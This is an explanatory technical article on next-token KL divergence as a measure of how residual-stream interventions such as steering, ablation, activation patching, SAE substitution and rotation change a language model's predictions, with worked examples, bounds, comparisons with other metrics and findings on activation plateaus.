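# Next-token KL divergence as a measure of how residual-stream interventions change a language model

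## What is changed and what is compared

Next-token KL divergence measures how far a change made inside a language model shifts the model's prediction of the next word. Researchers run the model on a text, then run it again on the same text while altering one of the vectors it computes. They compare the two predictions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The method is used mostly in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, and in steering, which controls a model's behaviour by editing its internal vectors instead of retraining it. It requires access to those vectors, so most published work uses models with downloadable weights, such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and more recently the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

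### From text to a next-token distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 of them. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(ℓ(t)) / Σₛ exp(ℓ(s))

Here ℓ(t) is the logit of token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is the next-token distribution. Only differences between logits matter, since adding the same constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

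The models are transformers, which carry one vector for each token of the input. The vector starts as a learned embedding of the token, and each layer then computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel that all the layers use but that does no processing itself. Each vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

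Each layer has two blocks. Attention brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, works on each token's vector alone. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, write the two updates for the vector h at token i as

h ← h + Attn(Norm(h₁, …, hᵢ))

h ← h + MLP(Norm(h))

where Norm rescales a vector to a standard size before the block uses it. Because the updates are additions, anything an experimenter puts into the residual stream stays there until a later layer writes something that cancels it. And because attention only looks backwards, a change at one token can affect the predictions at that token and at later ones, never at earlier ones. The token where the change goes in (the intervention position) and the token whose prediction the experimenter compares (the read position) can therefore be different.

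After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector into logits. It has one row, u(t), for each token in the vocabulary, and as Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, sets out, each logit is a dot product:

ℓ(t) = u(t) · h

Real models usually normalise h once more before this step. A token gets a high probability when h has a larger dot product with its unembedding vector than with those of other tokens.

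Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens, "mat", "floor" and "roof", with unembedding vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and its final residual vector is h = (2, 1). The logits are 2, 1 and 0, and softmax gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding the vector (0, 1) to h changes the logits to 2, 2 and 0, and the probabilities to 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. "Mat" was the most likely token and is now tied with "floor". "Roof" has also lost probability, although its logit did not change.

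### Ways of changing the vector

An intervention is a deliberate change to the residual stream during a forward pass, which is one run of the model from input tokens to logits. *Selective Steering* (2026) sorts steering methods into addition, projection and rotation. Interpretability researchers also often replace a residual-stream vector with one from another run or with an approximation of the original.

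Adding a vector is the simplest:

h′ = h + αd

The direction d has length 1, and α sets the strength. d may be random or may represent a concept. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, take 256 pairs of contrasting completions, average the model's vectors for each side, subtract one average from the other and rescale the difference to length 1. Steering usually means adding such a direction to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour.

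Removing a direction, or directional ablation, subtracts whatever component h has along d:

h′ = h − (d · h)d

Directional ablation has no coefficient to tune, so it cannot suppress the direction only partly. Older and cruder forms of ablation overwrite the activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

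Activation patching replaces the vector with one from a run on a different input:

h′ = h(donor)

In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves an activation, and writes it into the same place during a run on "The Colosseum is in". Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, a shift in the prediction from "Rome" towards "Paris" suggests that the patched activation carried information about the landmark. Ablating the same activation would have removed any other information it held, such as that the sentence is in English.

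A fourth kind of intervention relies on a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Its encoder maps h to a list z of non-negative coefficients, most of them zero. Its decoder matrix D holds the feature directions, and b is a constant vector:

h′ = SAE(h) = b + Dz

Substituting SAE(h) for h discards the reconstruction error, h − SAE(h), so the change in the model's output shows how much the model depended on what the SAE missed. An SAE also allows narrower patches. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, pick a small group of features, take the difference between the donor's and the recipient's coefficients for that group, decode it, and add it to the recipient's vector. The rest of the vector, including the reconstruction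 error, stays the same. Their sentence pairs differ in, for example, whether the subject is singular or plural, and they test whether the patch moves the model from "is" to "are".

Rotation turns h towards a direction s without changing its length. Let r be the length of h, and let v be the unit vector at right angles to s in the plane that h and s span, on the side where h lies. Then

h′ = r(γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

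where γ is the cosine of the angle that h′ should make with s. Since s and v are perpendicular and have length 1, the bracket has length 1 and h′ keeps the length r. Vu and Nguyen argue for rotation on the ground that the Norm step rescales each vector before a block uses it, which makes direction matter more than length. That argument has limits. Aparin and Gaintseva compared steering methods on seven models and found that, at strong rotations, letting the vector grow modestly cut perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text) by up to 1.8 times, with little change in the steering effect. Length can matter in spite of Norm because a longer vector makes every later layer's addition smaller by comparison.

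All five interventions amount to adding a vector to h, but they differ in what determines its length. The experimenter sets the length directly only in plain addition.

| Intervention | Vector added to h | Length of the added vector |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | αd | the chosen strength α |
| Directional ablation | −(d · h)d | the size of h's component along d |
| Patching from another run | h(donor) − h | the distance between the two runs' vectors |
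| SAE substitution | SAE(h) − h | the size of the reconstruction error |
| Rotation | h′ − h | 2r sin(φ/2), where φ is the angle turned |

### The comparison

Call the unmodified run the base run and the run with the intervention the perturbed run, and write p and q for their next-token distributions at the read position. Next-token KL is

KL(base || perturbed) = Σₜ p(t) ln( p(t) / q(t) )

with the sum over the whole vocabulary. Each token contributes the logarithm of the factor by which its probability fell, weighted by its probability in the base run. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. In the toy example above the KL is 0.106 nats.

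KL depends on the order of the two runs, and putting the perturbed run first in the same example gives 0.117. Zhang and colleagues put the base run first, as does *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024). *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses KL as a penalty to keep steering gentle, puts the steered run first. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the choice by using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that compares each distribution with the average of the two. Numbers from these conventions are not directly comparable.

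The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a text without any change and record the next-token distribution at the read position.
2. Run the same model on exactly the same tokens, but at a chosen layer and intervention position replace h with h′. The later layers compute as usual from the altered vector.
3. Compute the KL between the two distributions at the read position.
4. Repeat for many texts and average.

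In a typical experiment, Lee and Heimersheim add αd to the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 6, at every token position in 16,000 web-text passages of 128 tokens each. One forward pass produces a next-token distribution at every position, so each passage yields 128 comparisons, and the averages cover about 2 million tokens.

Patching involves two prompts. In the procedure above, the base and perturbed runs see the same tokens, and the donor run only supplies the replacement vector. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, instead patch an activation from a clean prompt into a run on a corrupted prompt. They report how much closer the patch brings the output to the clean run's output, as a difference between two KLs. A large value of their measure means that the patch restored the clean run's behaviour, whereas a large next-token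 KL in the procedure above means that the patch disturbed the base run's behaviour.

Teacher forcing feeds both runs the same fixed text, so any difference in their predictions at a given position comes from the intervention. In free generation, each run continues from its own output. Once the runs have picked different tokens, a comparison at, say, the tenth generated token mixes the direct effect of the intervention with the effect of the different preceding text. Entesari and colleagues define their penalty over text that the steered model writes, so the KL for a whole response is the sum of the expected KLs at each token. Guda computes a KL from a single pass and, separately, keeps interventions on during generation to measure how soon and in what way the text departs from the original.

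### Why researchers use it

The main attraction of next-token KL is that the experimenter has to specify very little. Measuring accuracy requires a correct answer and a model that usually finds it. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), a study of a transformer with a modified residual stream, turned to KL because only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts passed the check that the model knew the answer. Logit difference is the logit of a right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, so both tokens must be picked in advance. Evaluating generated text requires some way to score it and takes longer. Aparin and Gaintseva sample 128 tokens for each continuation and, for toxicity, pass the text to a classifier. Next-token KL needs one forward pass per intervention, plus a base run that the experimenter can reuse, and calculating the KL takes little compute compared with a forward pass.

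KL is also positive whenever any token's probability changes, up or down. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, found this useful in an algorithm that strips a model down to the connections it needs for one task. The algorithm tries removing each connection by replacing its activations with those from a corrupted prompt, and makes the removal permanent if the average KL from the full model rises by less than a threshold. When they used logit difference instead, the stripped-down model's score swung between 1.5 and 5.0 within a single run, compared with 3.55 for the circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. A removal that pushed the score too high could therefore look like an improvement, whereas any departure from the full model's distribution makes KL positive. Conmy and colleagues called KL the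 "least flawed" of the metrics they tried, though it did less well on one of their tasks, completing Python documentation.

This breadth is also the main objection to KL. Take the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right continuation is "Mary". A component that raises the logits of both names equally will change the KL, but it won't change the model's preference between the names or their logit difference. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most when metrics disagree, and Zhang and Nanda also recommend it, though they accept KL as reasonable. KL is better for measuring whether the output as a whole has changed, while logit difference is better for questions about one particular answer.

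A KL figure on its own also leaves out most of what the experimenter did. Guda halved the size of thousands of dimensions of the residual stream in one experiment, and in another completely scrambled about four dimensions that lie close to the model's prediction. The average KL was 0.047 nats for the halving and 0.052 for the scrambling. Making sense of such numbers means asking:

- How strong was the intervention, and how would the KL have changed at other strengths?
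- What would a different perturbation have done at the same place, and which one makes a fair comparison?
- Which texts went into the average, and would other texts have given a different result?
- At which token did the change go in, and at which token did the experimenter read the output?
- How did the experimenter average over tokens, prompts and random draws, and how uncertain is the average?

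## What a KL value says about two distributions

Guda's two interventions both produced an average KL of about 0.05 nats, but readers can't tell from that value alone whether the change is large or small. The scale is easier to understand with distributions over only two or three tokens, because the whole sum fits on one line.

### Three small shifts

Suppose the base run gives "cat" a probability of 0.55 and "dog" 0.45, and the intervention swaps them:

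KL = 0.55 ln(0.55/0.45) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.55) = 0.1104 − 0.0903 = 0.0201 nats

"Dog" is now the most likely token, so greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, would produce a different word. Random sampling from the distribution would pick "cat" only ten percentage points less often than before.

Now suppose the base run gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, and the intervention moves them to 0.9 and 0.1:

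KL = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) = −0.2433 + 0.5545 = 0.3112 nats

This KL is more than fifteen times larger, but greedy decoding still picks "cat". The divergence comes from "dog", whose probability was substantial in the base run and fell by three quarters.

Finally, take a rare token with probability 0.0001 in the base run and 0.01 in the perturbed run. All the other tokens shrink in proportion, from a total of 0.9999 to 0.99, so a single term covers them:

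KL = 0.0001 ln(0.0001/0.01) + 0.9999 ln(0.9999/0.99) = −0.00046 + 0.00995 = 0.0095 nats

The token has become a hundred times more likely, and the KL is less than half that of the cat-and-dog swap.

### Which run comes first

With the base run supplying the weights, the rare token's own term is tiny, and nearly all of the 0.0095 nats comes from the one per cent or so that every other token lost. Putting the perturbed run first changes the weights:

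KL(perturbed || base) = 0.01 ln(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.9999) = 0.0461 − 0.0099 = 0.0362 nats

The gap between the two KL directions widens as the token's probability rises further. If it goes from 0.0001 to 0.5, the KL is 0.69 nats with the base run first and 3.9 with the perturbed run first. If it starts at 0.000001 instead, the base-first KL is still 0.69, but the perturbed-first KL is 6.2. The base-first KL depends almost entirely on how much probability the token takes from the others, while the perturbed-first KL also depends on how unlikely the token was in the base run.

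To test whether an intervention destroyed the model's normal predictions, an experimenter should put the base run first in the KL divergence. Putting the perturbed run first is better for catching output that the original model would almost never have produced, which makes it a natural choice for a steering penalty like that of Entesari and colleagues.

KL has no upper limit in either direction. If a token's probability falls from 0.01 to 10⁻¹⁰, KL(base || perturbed) is 0.17 nats, although only one percentage point of probability has moved. Every further tenfold drop adds another 0.023 nats, and at exactly zero the KL is infinite. Apart from rounding, softmax never produces an exact zero, so KLs from real models are finite. But a few positions with extreme probability ratios can dominate an average.

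### What a KL value guarantees

Pinsker's inequality turns a KL into a limit on how far probabilities can have moved. It uses the total variation distance, TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. TV is also the largest change in the probability of any set of tokens, such as all the verbs or all the words that begin a refusal. The inequality is

KL ≥ 2 TV², or equivalently TV ≤ √(KL/2)

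For the cat-and-dog swap, TV is 0.10 and the minimum KL is 0.0200, almost exactly the true value. For the move from 0.6 to 0.9, TV is 0.30 and the minimum is 0.18, against a true KL of 0.31. For the rare token, TV is 0.0099 and the minimum is 0.0002, about a fiftieth of the true KL. So a small KL guarantees that little probability has moved, but a large KL does not guarantee that much has moved.

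Pinsker's inequality also holds for averages. An average KL of 0.05 nats means that the average TV is at most 0.16, so in both of Guda's experiments the probability of any set of tokens moved by no more than about 16 percentage points on average. Above 2 nats the inequality gives no information, because TV can never exceed 1.

Pinsker's inequality also connects KL to the words a model produces. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, wanted to measure how much each retrieved document influenced a question-answering system's answers, using the KL between the next-token distributions with and without the document. Their software did not provide token probabilities, so they could only delete a document, generate the answer again and check whether the text had changed. They therefore proved a lower bound on the KL when the text changes. The proof does not depend on what caused the shift in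 the distribution, so it also applies to changes in the residual stream.

The result needs three assumptions. Both runs use greedy decoding. The comparison is at the first token where the two answers differ, so both runs have the same preceding text. And at that token the base run is confident, which means that it gives its top choice a probability of at least 1 − ε, for some ε below one half. Then

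KL(base || perturbed) ≥ 2(½ − ε)²

The proof is short:

1. Let w be the base run's top token, so that p(w) ≥ 1 − ε.
2. The perturbed run picks a different token, w′, so q(w′) ≥ q(w). The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so q(w) ≤ ½.
3. The probability of w has therefore fallen by at least ½ − ε, and TV is at least that large.
4. Pinsker's inequality turns this into the minimum KL.

As ε approaches zero, the minimum KL given by Pinsker's inequality approaches half a nat. This bound is somewhat loose. The smallest shift that changes the most likely token brings w down to a tie with a single competitor, and computing its KL directly gives a higher minimum of ln 2 + (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε) + ε ln ε.

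| Base run's probability for its top token | Minimum KL to change it, by Pinsker | Minimum KL, computed directly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.131 |
| 0.90 | 0.320 | 0.368 |
| 0.99 | 0.480 | 0.637 |

If the base run gives its top token a probability of 0.9 and the KL at that position is 0.1 nats, the greedy choice cannot have changed. When the top token has a probability below one half, that probability alone does not set a minimum KL for changing the greedy choice, which can change at a KL near zero. For example, if the two leading tokens have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.28, a KL of about 0.0003 nats is enough to make them equal.

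KL can be positive at a position where the model's answer has not changed. In Faizan and Alharthi's example, two token probabilities move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, so the top token stays the same. They give the KL as 0.092 nats, but the formula gives 0.226. Either value is positive, so the conclusion holds.

### Other measures of the same shifts

Researchers use several other measures for the same comparison, and these rank the three shifts differently.

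| Measure | "Cat" 0.55 → 0.45 | "Cat" 0.6 → 0.9 | Rare token 0.0001 → 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(base \|\| perturbed) | 0.020 | 0.311 | 0.0095 |
| KL(perturbed \|\| base) | 0.020 | 0.226 | 0.036 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.005 | 0.063 | 0.003 |
| Change in logit difference | −0.40 | +1.79 | +4.62 if it includes the rare token, otherwise 0 |
| Change in the token's probability | −0.10 | +0.30 | +0.0099 |
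| Top token | changes | stays | stays |
| Change in loss if this token comes next | +0.20 | −0.41 | −4.61 |
| Change in loss if another token comes next | −0.20 | +1.39 | +0.01 |

The logit difference between two tokens is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For the rare token, it gives either the largest change in the table or none, depending on which two tokens the experimenter chose. Heimersheim and Nanda favour it because the residual stream is a sum, and each component's contribution adds to the logits. A component that always raises one name by 1 logit over another adds 1 to the logit difference, whatever the rest of the model does. The component's effect on probability depends on the starting point. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. KL also depends on the starting point, because it uses probabilities as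 weights.

Logit difference can also be misleading. In patching experiments, the corrupted run usually puts a high probability on the wrong answer. A patch that only damages the model pushes its output towards a uniform distribution, which makes the wrong answer less likely and so improves the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the logits of the two answers separately.

Top-token agreement and other rank-based measures change only when one token overtakes another. For example, when Heimersheim and Nanda patched GPT-2 medium layer by layer on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", the rank of "Paris" jumped around layer 15 and barely changed at other layers. Its probability jumped around layer 17, where the logit difference rose only modestly, and its log-probability flattened out after that because "Paris" was already the top answer.

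The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) is a bounded alternative to KL. It averages the KL of each distribution from their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2. Since m(t) is at least half of p(t), the ratio p(t)/m(t) cannot exceed 2, and JS cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) studies how hints about a user's race, gender or age change a model's film recommendations. To find the layers responsible, it patches activations from a conversation with hints into a neutral one. It uses JS because the first piece of a film title can have a substantial probability in one conversation and almost none in the other, which can make KL arbitrarily large.

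Because Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence has a ceiling, it barely distinguishes between large shifts. Suppose a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.001 in one experiment and from 0.99 to 0.000001 in another, and one other token has all the remaining probability. The KL values are 6.8 and 13.6 nats, while the JS values are 0.661 and 0.665 nats. The choice of measure may not matter much for ranking layers. When Yan and colleagues replaced JS with a symmetric form of KL or with total variation, seven to nine of their top ten layers stayed the same.

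### What the patching studies found

The debate over metrics began with activation patching, where researchers use a score to decide which parts of a model matter for a task. Zhang and Nanda compared these scores in 2023. In one experiment, they ran GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and patched the outputs of the MLP blocks from one prompt into the other. Measured by the probability of the right answer, the total effect at the last token of the subject was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens. Measured by logit difference, it was only 1.22 times as large. When they corrupted the subject with random noise instead of swapping it, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the choice of metric changed which tokens appeared to matter more.

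Zhang and Nanda's other main experiment used sentences like the one about John, Mary and the milk. Earlier researchers had found two attention heads in GPT-2 small that reduce the model's preference for the right name. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its score was more than two standard deviations from the average. In the corrupted run, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03, and the cut-off was a fall of 0.027. One of the two heads lowered it by only 0.022 and so missed the cut-off, but logit difference and KL both detected it. Zhang and Nanda concluded that researchers should generally avoid probability as a metric.

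In these experiments, KL wrongly scored a helpful head in the first layer as harmful when the corruption was noise. Probability gave the same wrong result, as did logit difference, though less strongly. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the error comes from the noise, which appears to disrupt that head's normal behaviour, rather than from the metric.

Conmy and colleagues, who favoured KL, compared the circuits their algorithm found with circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. They scored the match on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. On the John-and-Mary task, the algorithm scored 0.87 with KL and 0.59 with the task's own metric, logit difference. On a task where the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, the scores were 0.85 and 0.46. But for an older method that ranks components by their gradients, the task metrics did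 slightly better than KL on both tasks.

Zhang and Nanda found both harmful heads with logit difference, but Conmy and colleagues never recovered them with logit difference, and recovered them with KL only at very small thresholds. The results differ because the two studies used the score differently. Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time, so a harmful head stood out with a negative score. Conmy and colleagues used an algorithm that removes connections. When it tries to keep the logit difference high, it discards a harmful head because removing that head raises the score.

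Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise computing several metrics. They expect the choice of metric to matter most in exploratory work, and much less when a researcher is confirming a circuit that is already well understood.

Researchers have not settled on one metric since. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes logit difference as the general recommendation, but also cites work on the John-and-Mary task in which no combination of metric and corruption method recovered the whole circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses a difference in probabilities and lists logit difference and KL as common alternatives. *MechRL* (2026), which trains an AI agent to find circuits, rewards it with a score based on KL:

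f = 1 − KL / KL(cut)

Here KL(cut) is the divergence after removing every connection, so a perfect circuit has a score f of 1 and an empty one has a score of 0. When f is 0.95, the remaining KL is 0.2 nats if KL(cut) is 4 nats, but 0.05 nats if KL(cut) is 1 nat. Readers therefore need both f and KL(cut) to know how close the circuit comes to the model.

### Which shifts should count

Another alternative to KL is cross-entropy loss, which language models are trained to minimise. The loss is −ln of the probability the model gave to the token t that came next in the text. An intervention therefore changes the loss by ln p(t) − ln q(t), where p and q are the base and perturbed distributions. KL(base || perturbed) averages this change over all possible next tokens, weighted by the base run's probabilities, so it is the expected increase in loss if the next token were drawn from the base run's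 distribution.

The change in average loss can differ from the KL when real text does not follow the original model's predictions. In the earlier example, the intervention shifts the probabilities from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.1, which gives a KL of 0.311 nats however often "cat" actually comes next. If "cat" comes next 60% of the time, the loss also rises by 0.311 nats on average. If "cat" comes next 90% of the time, the loss falls by 0.226 nats, because the intervention has improved the model's predictions.

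Researchers disagree about whether to judge an intervention by KL or by the increase in loss, particularly when they replace an activation with an SAE's approximation of it. Some doubt that an SAE should reproduce every detail of the model's output. If the original model gave the correct token a clearly higher probability than the altered one does, the SAE has probably missed something the model had learned, but shifts among the other tokens may just be noise that needs no explanation. Researchers can also interpret an increase in loss by estimating how much less training would have produced the same loss, and KL has no comparable reference point. An increase from 1.5 to 2.0 nats is equivalent to losing far more training than one from 4.5 to 5.0.

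Defenders of KL reply that the goal is to understand this particular model, including its mistakes. Suppose the right word has a probability of 0.2 in both runs, while the base run gives 0.7 to one wrong word and 0.1 to another, and the perturbed run reverses these two. The loss is unchanged, but the KL is 1.17 nats because the model now makes a different confident mistake. Some critics of KL accept that such cases are worth explaining. Averaging over tokens can hide even more changes from the loss, since increases on some tokens cancel decreases on others. KL values cannot cancel because they are never negative.

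KL seems better than the change in loss for checking whether an altered model still behaves like the original, because the loss can stay the same even when the predictions are very different. The change in loss is still worth reporting because it shows whether the predictions got better or worse.

Gurnee, who had used KL to measure how much SAEs disturb GPT-2, defended it as a compromise because, unlike measures that compare log-probabilities directly, it gives little weight to changes in tokens that the original model considered unlikely. For the rare token in the example above, the squared change in log-probability is 21, while the KL is 0.0095. But this defence holds only when the base run is the first argument of the KL, and probability is an imperfect guide to importance. If "big" and "large" swap probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the KL is 0.21 nats, ten times that of the cat-and-dog swap,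 although the sentence's meaning hardly changes.

Gurnee also accepted that some of any KL may be noise, and that researchers need good baselines to find out how much.

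## How KL grows with the strength of the intervention

Comparing an intervention with its baseline requires choosing a strength, and KL does not rise in proportion to strength. For very small changes to the residual stream, KL follows a short formula. For larger changes the formula becomes inaccurate, sometimes abruptly, because the model's later layers can absorb a change up to a certain size, beyond which their output shifts suddenly.

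### The small-change formula

Let Δ(t) be the amount by which an intervention changes the logit of token t. Putting the softmax formula into the definition of KL gives

KL(base || perturbed) = ln( Σₜ p(t) exp(Δ(t)) ) − Σₜ p(t) Δ(t)

This is exact. When the changes are small, the logarithm is approximately the average of Δ under p plus half its variance. The second sum subtracts the average, which leaves

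KL ≈ ½ Varₚ(Δ)

KL is therefore about half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability in the base run.

The logit changes depend on the perturbation αd through all the later layers. The Jacobian J is a matrix of slopes: it holds the rate at which each logit changes as each coordinate of h changes. For small α, Δ ≈ αJd, and writing the variance as a matrix product gives

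KL ≈ ½ α² dᵀJᵀ( diag(p) − ppᵀ )Jd

Here ᵀ marks a transpose, and diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of the probabilities. The matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ is the Fisher information of the softmax. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) uses the product Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J to measure which small changes to a hidden state affect the prediction, and *FishBack* (2026) uses the same geometry to choose steering directions.

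J changes as h moves, but this curvature of the network does not add another term in α². *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) shows that the curvature is multiplied by the slope of KL at the unperturbed point, which is zero because KL is at its minimum when the two runs agree.

Because KL has zero slope at zero strength, a researcher who defines sensitivity as that slope will get zero for every direction. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) raises a similar problem for the average change in loss, and uses signed measures of the steering effect instead. KL also doesn't show the sign of a small change, because adding αd and subtracting it give the same value to second order. The order of the two runs doesn't matter for small changes either, because both KL directions share the same quadratic term, as *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) notes. This is why the cat-and-dog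 swap gave 0.020 nats either way.

For small changes, KL grows with the square of the strength α, so doubling α multiplies KL by four, and a tenfold increase turns 0.001 nats into 0.1. The square root of KL grows roughly in proportion to α, which makes it the better scale for comparing small effects. If two directions of equal length produce 0.01 and 0.04 nats, the second moves the logits twice as much. If doubling α multiplies KL by something far from four, the small-change formula no longer applies.

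*Jacobian Scopes* also derives the average over random directions. For a vector with n dimensions, the average KL is α²/(2n) times the trace of the matrix Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. In the last hidden state of Llama-3.2 1B, measured on 1,000 passages, a single direction accounted for about 37% of the trace on average, and ten directions for about 65%. That state has 2,048 dimensions, so a small push along the most sensitive direction produces roughly 750 times the KL of an average random push of the same length. This is consistent with Guda's result that scrambling about four dimensions had as much effect as halving thousands.

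### Why confident predictions look insensitive

With only two possible tokens, the variance has a simple form. If the base run gives one of them probability p, and the intervention changes the logit difference between them by δ, then

KL ≈ ½ p(1 − p) δ²

When an intervention raises the logit difference by δ = 0.2, the KL is about 0.005 nats if the token's original probability p was 0.5, and about 0.0002 nats if p was 0.99. The KL is 25 times smaller where the model was confident. The token's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.55 in the first case and from 0.990 to 0.992 in the second. To produce 0.005 nats at p = 0.99, the intervention would have to shift the logit difference by about 1, five times as much.

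A low KL can mean that the intervention hardly affected the model's computation, or only that the model was already confident about the next token. Averages over ordinary text give more weight to positions where the model was uncertain. A model that makes more confident predictions can look more robust than another whose logits move just as far. Reporting the logit change alongside the KL distinguishes a weak effect on the computation from a confident prediction.

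Researchers can avoid the dependence on confidence by settling for an upper limit. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, steered reasoning models towards shorter solutions and wanted a strength that would keep the KL below a budget of 0.001 nats. They proved that

KL ≤ ¼ ‖Δ‖²

where ‖Δ‖² is the sum of the squared logit changes. The limit is nearly exact for two equally likely tokens whose logits move by +0.1 and −0.1, where it gives 0.005. At p = 0.99 it still gives 0.005, against a true value of 0.0002.

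Adding a limit L on how fast J changes along the steering direction, they obtained a bound in terms of the strength α:

KL ≤ ¼ a²α² + ¼ aLα³ + (1/16) L²α⁴

Here a is the length of the vector Jd. The cubic and quartic terms allow for curvature in the network. Azizi and colleagues estimated a and L from 50 hidden states, taking the median for a and the 95th percentile for L. The resulting strength is a sensible default, but the proof no longer guarantees that KL stays within the budget at every token, because half of the sampled states were more sensitive than the median.

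### Where the formula fails

The formula describes the limit of vanishing strength. As *GIF* (2026) points out about its own version, it does not say how large the error is at any particular strength, or whether the error is similar in all directions. The three shifts from the previous section show how much the softmax alone can spoil it:

| Shift | Change in logit difference | KL by the formula | True KL |
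|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat" 0.55 → 0.45 | −0.40 | 0.0199 | 0.0201 |
| "Cat" 0.6 → 0.9 | +1.79 | 0.385 | 0.311 |
| Rare token 0.0001 → 0.01 | +4.62 | 0.0011 | 0.0095 |

The formula uses the base probabilities throughout, so it doesn't account for changes in the variance. It overestimates the KL as "cat" approaches certainty, because the variance shrinks. When the rare token gains probability, the variance grows and the formula gives only about a ninth of the true KL.

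The later layers cause a second kind of error, because the logits do not move in proportion to α. When α is very large, the added vector is much larger than everything else in h. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) observed in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that, in models that normalise their updates, a block of layers then does little more than add a constant. The model also normalises h before the unembedding, so its prediction at that token should approach the one d alone would produce, and the KL should stop growing. At moderate strengths, the main departure from proportionality is the activation plateau, a range of perturbations over which the output hardly changes.

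### Activation plateaus and stable regions

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, ran GPT-2 small on ten-token passages of web text. They changed the residual stream near the start of the model, at the last token only, and measured the KL of the prediction at that token. In one version they rotated the vector towards a random direction, keeping its length fixed. When the starting vector came from real text, the KL barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, which moves a vector by roughly two-thirds of its length. When they started from a random vector drawn from a normal distribution, the KL had no such flat stretch.

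In their second experiment, rotating a real activation towards another real activation made the KL jump at a smaller angle than rotating it towards a random one. Heimersheim has been less confident in this result since September 2024, when work with Lee suggested that the choice of random directions might explain much of the difference.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts, A and B, and replaced the last token's vector after the first layer with a mixture of the two prompts' vectors, moving from A's to B's in 50 steps. At each step they measured the L2 (straight-line) distance, rather than KL, between the final-layer vector and the one from the unmodified run on A.

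For prompts with dissimilar endings, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in", the distance stayed flat, jumped, and then stayed flat again. For the similar prompts "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it rose almost linearly. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the residual stream contains stable regions, within which the output changes little, and that similar prompts tend to share a region. The difference in logits between the two prompts' top predictions followed much the same pattern, so the jump also appears in the predictions.

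They then repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, while randomly initialised models showed almost straight lines. Results were similar in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

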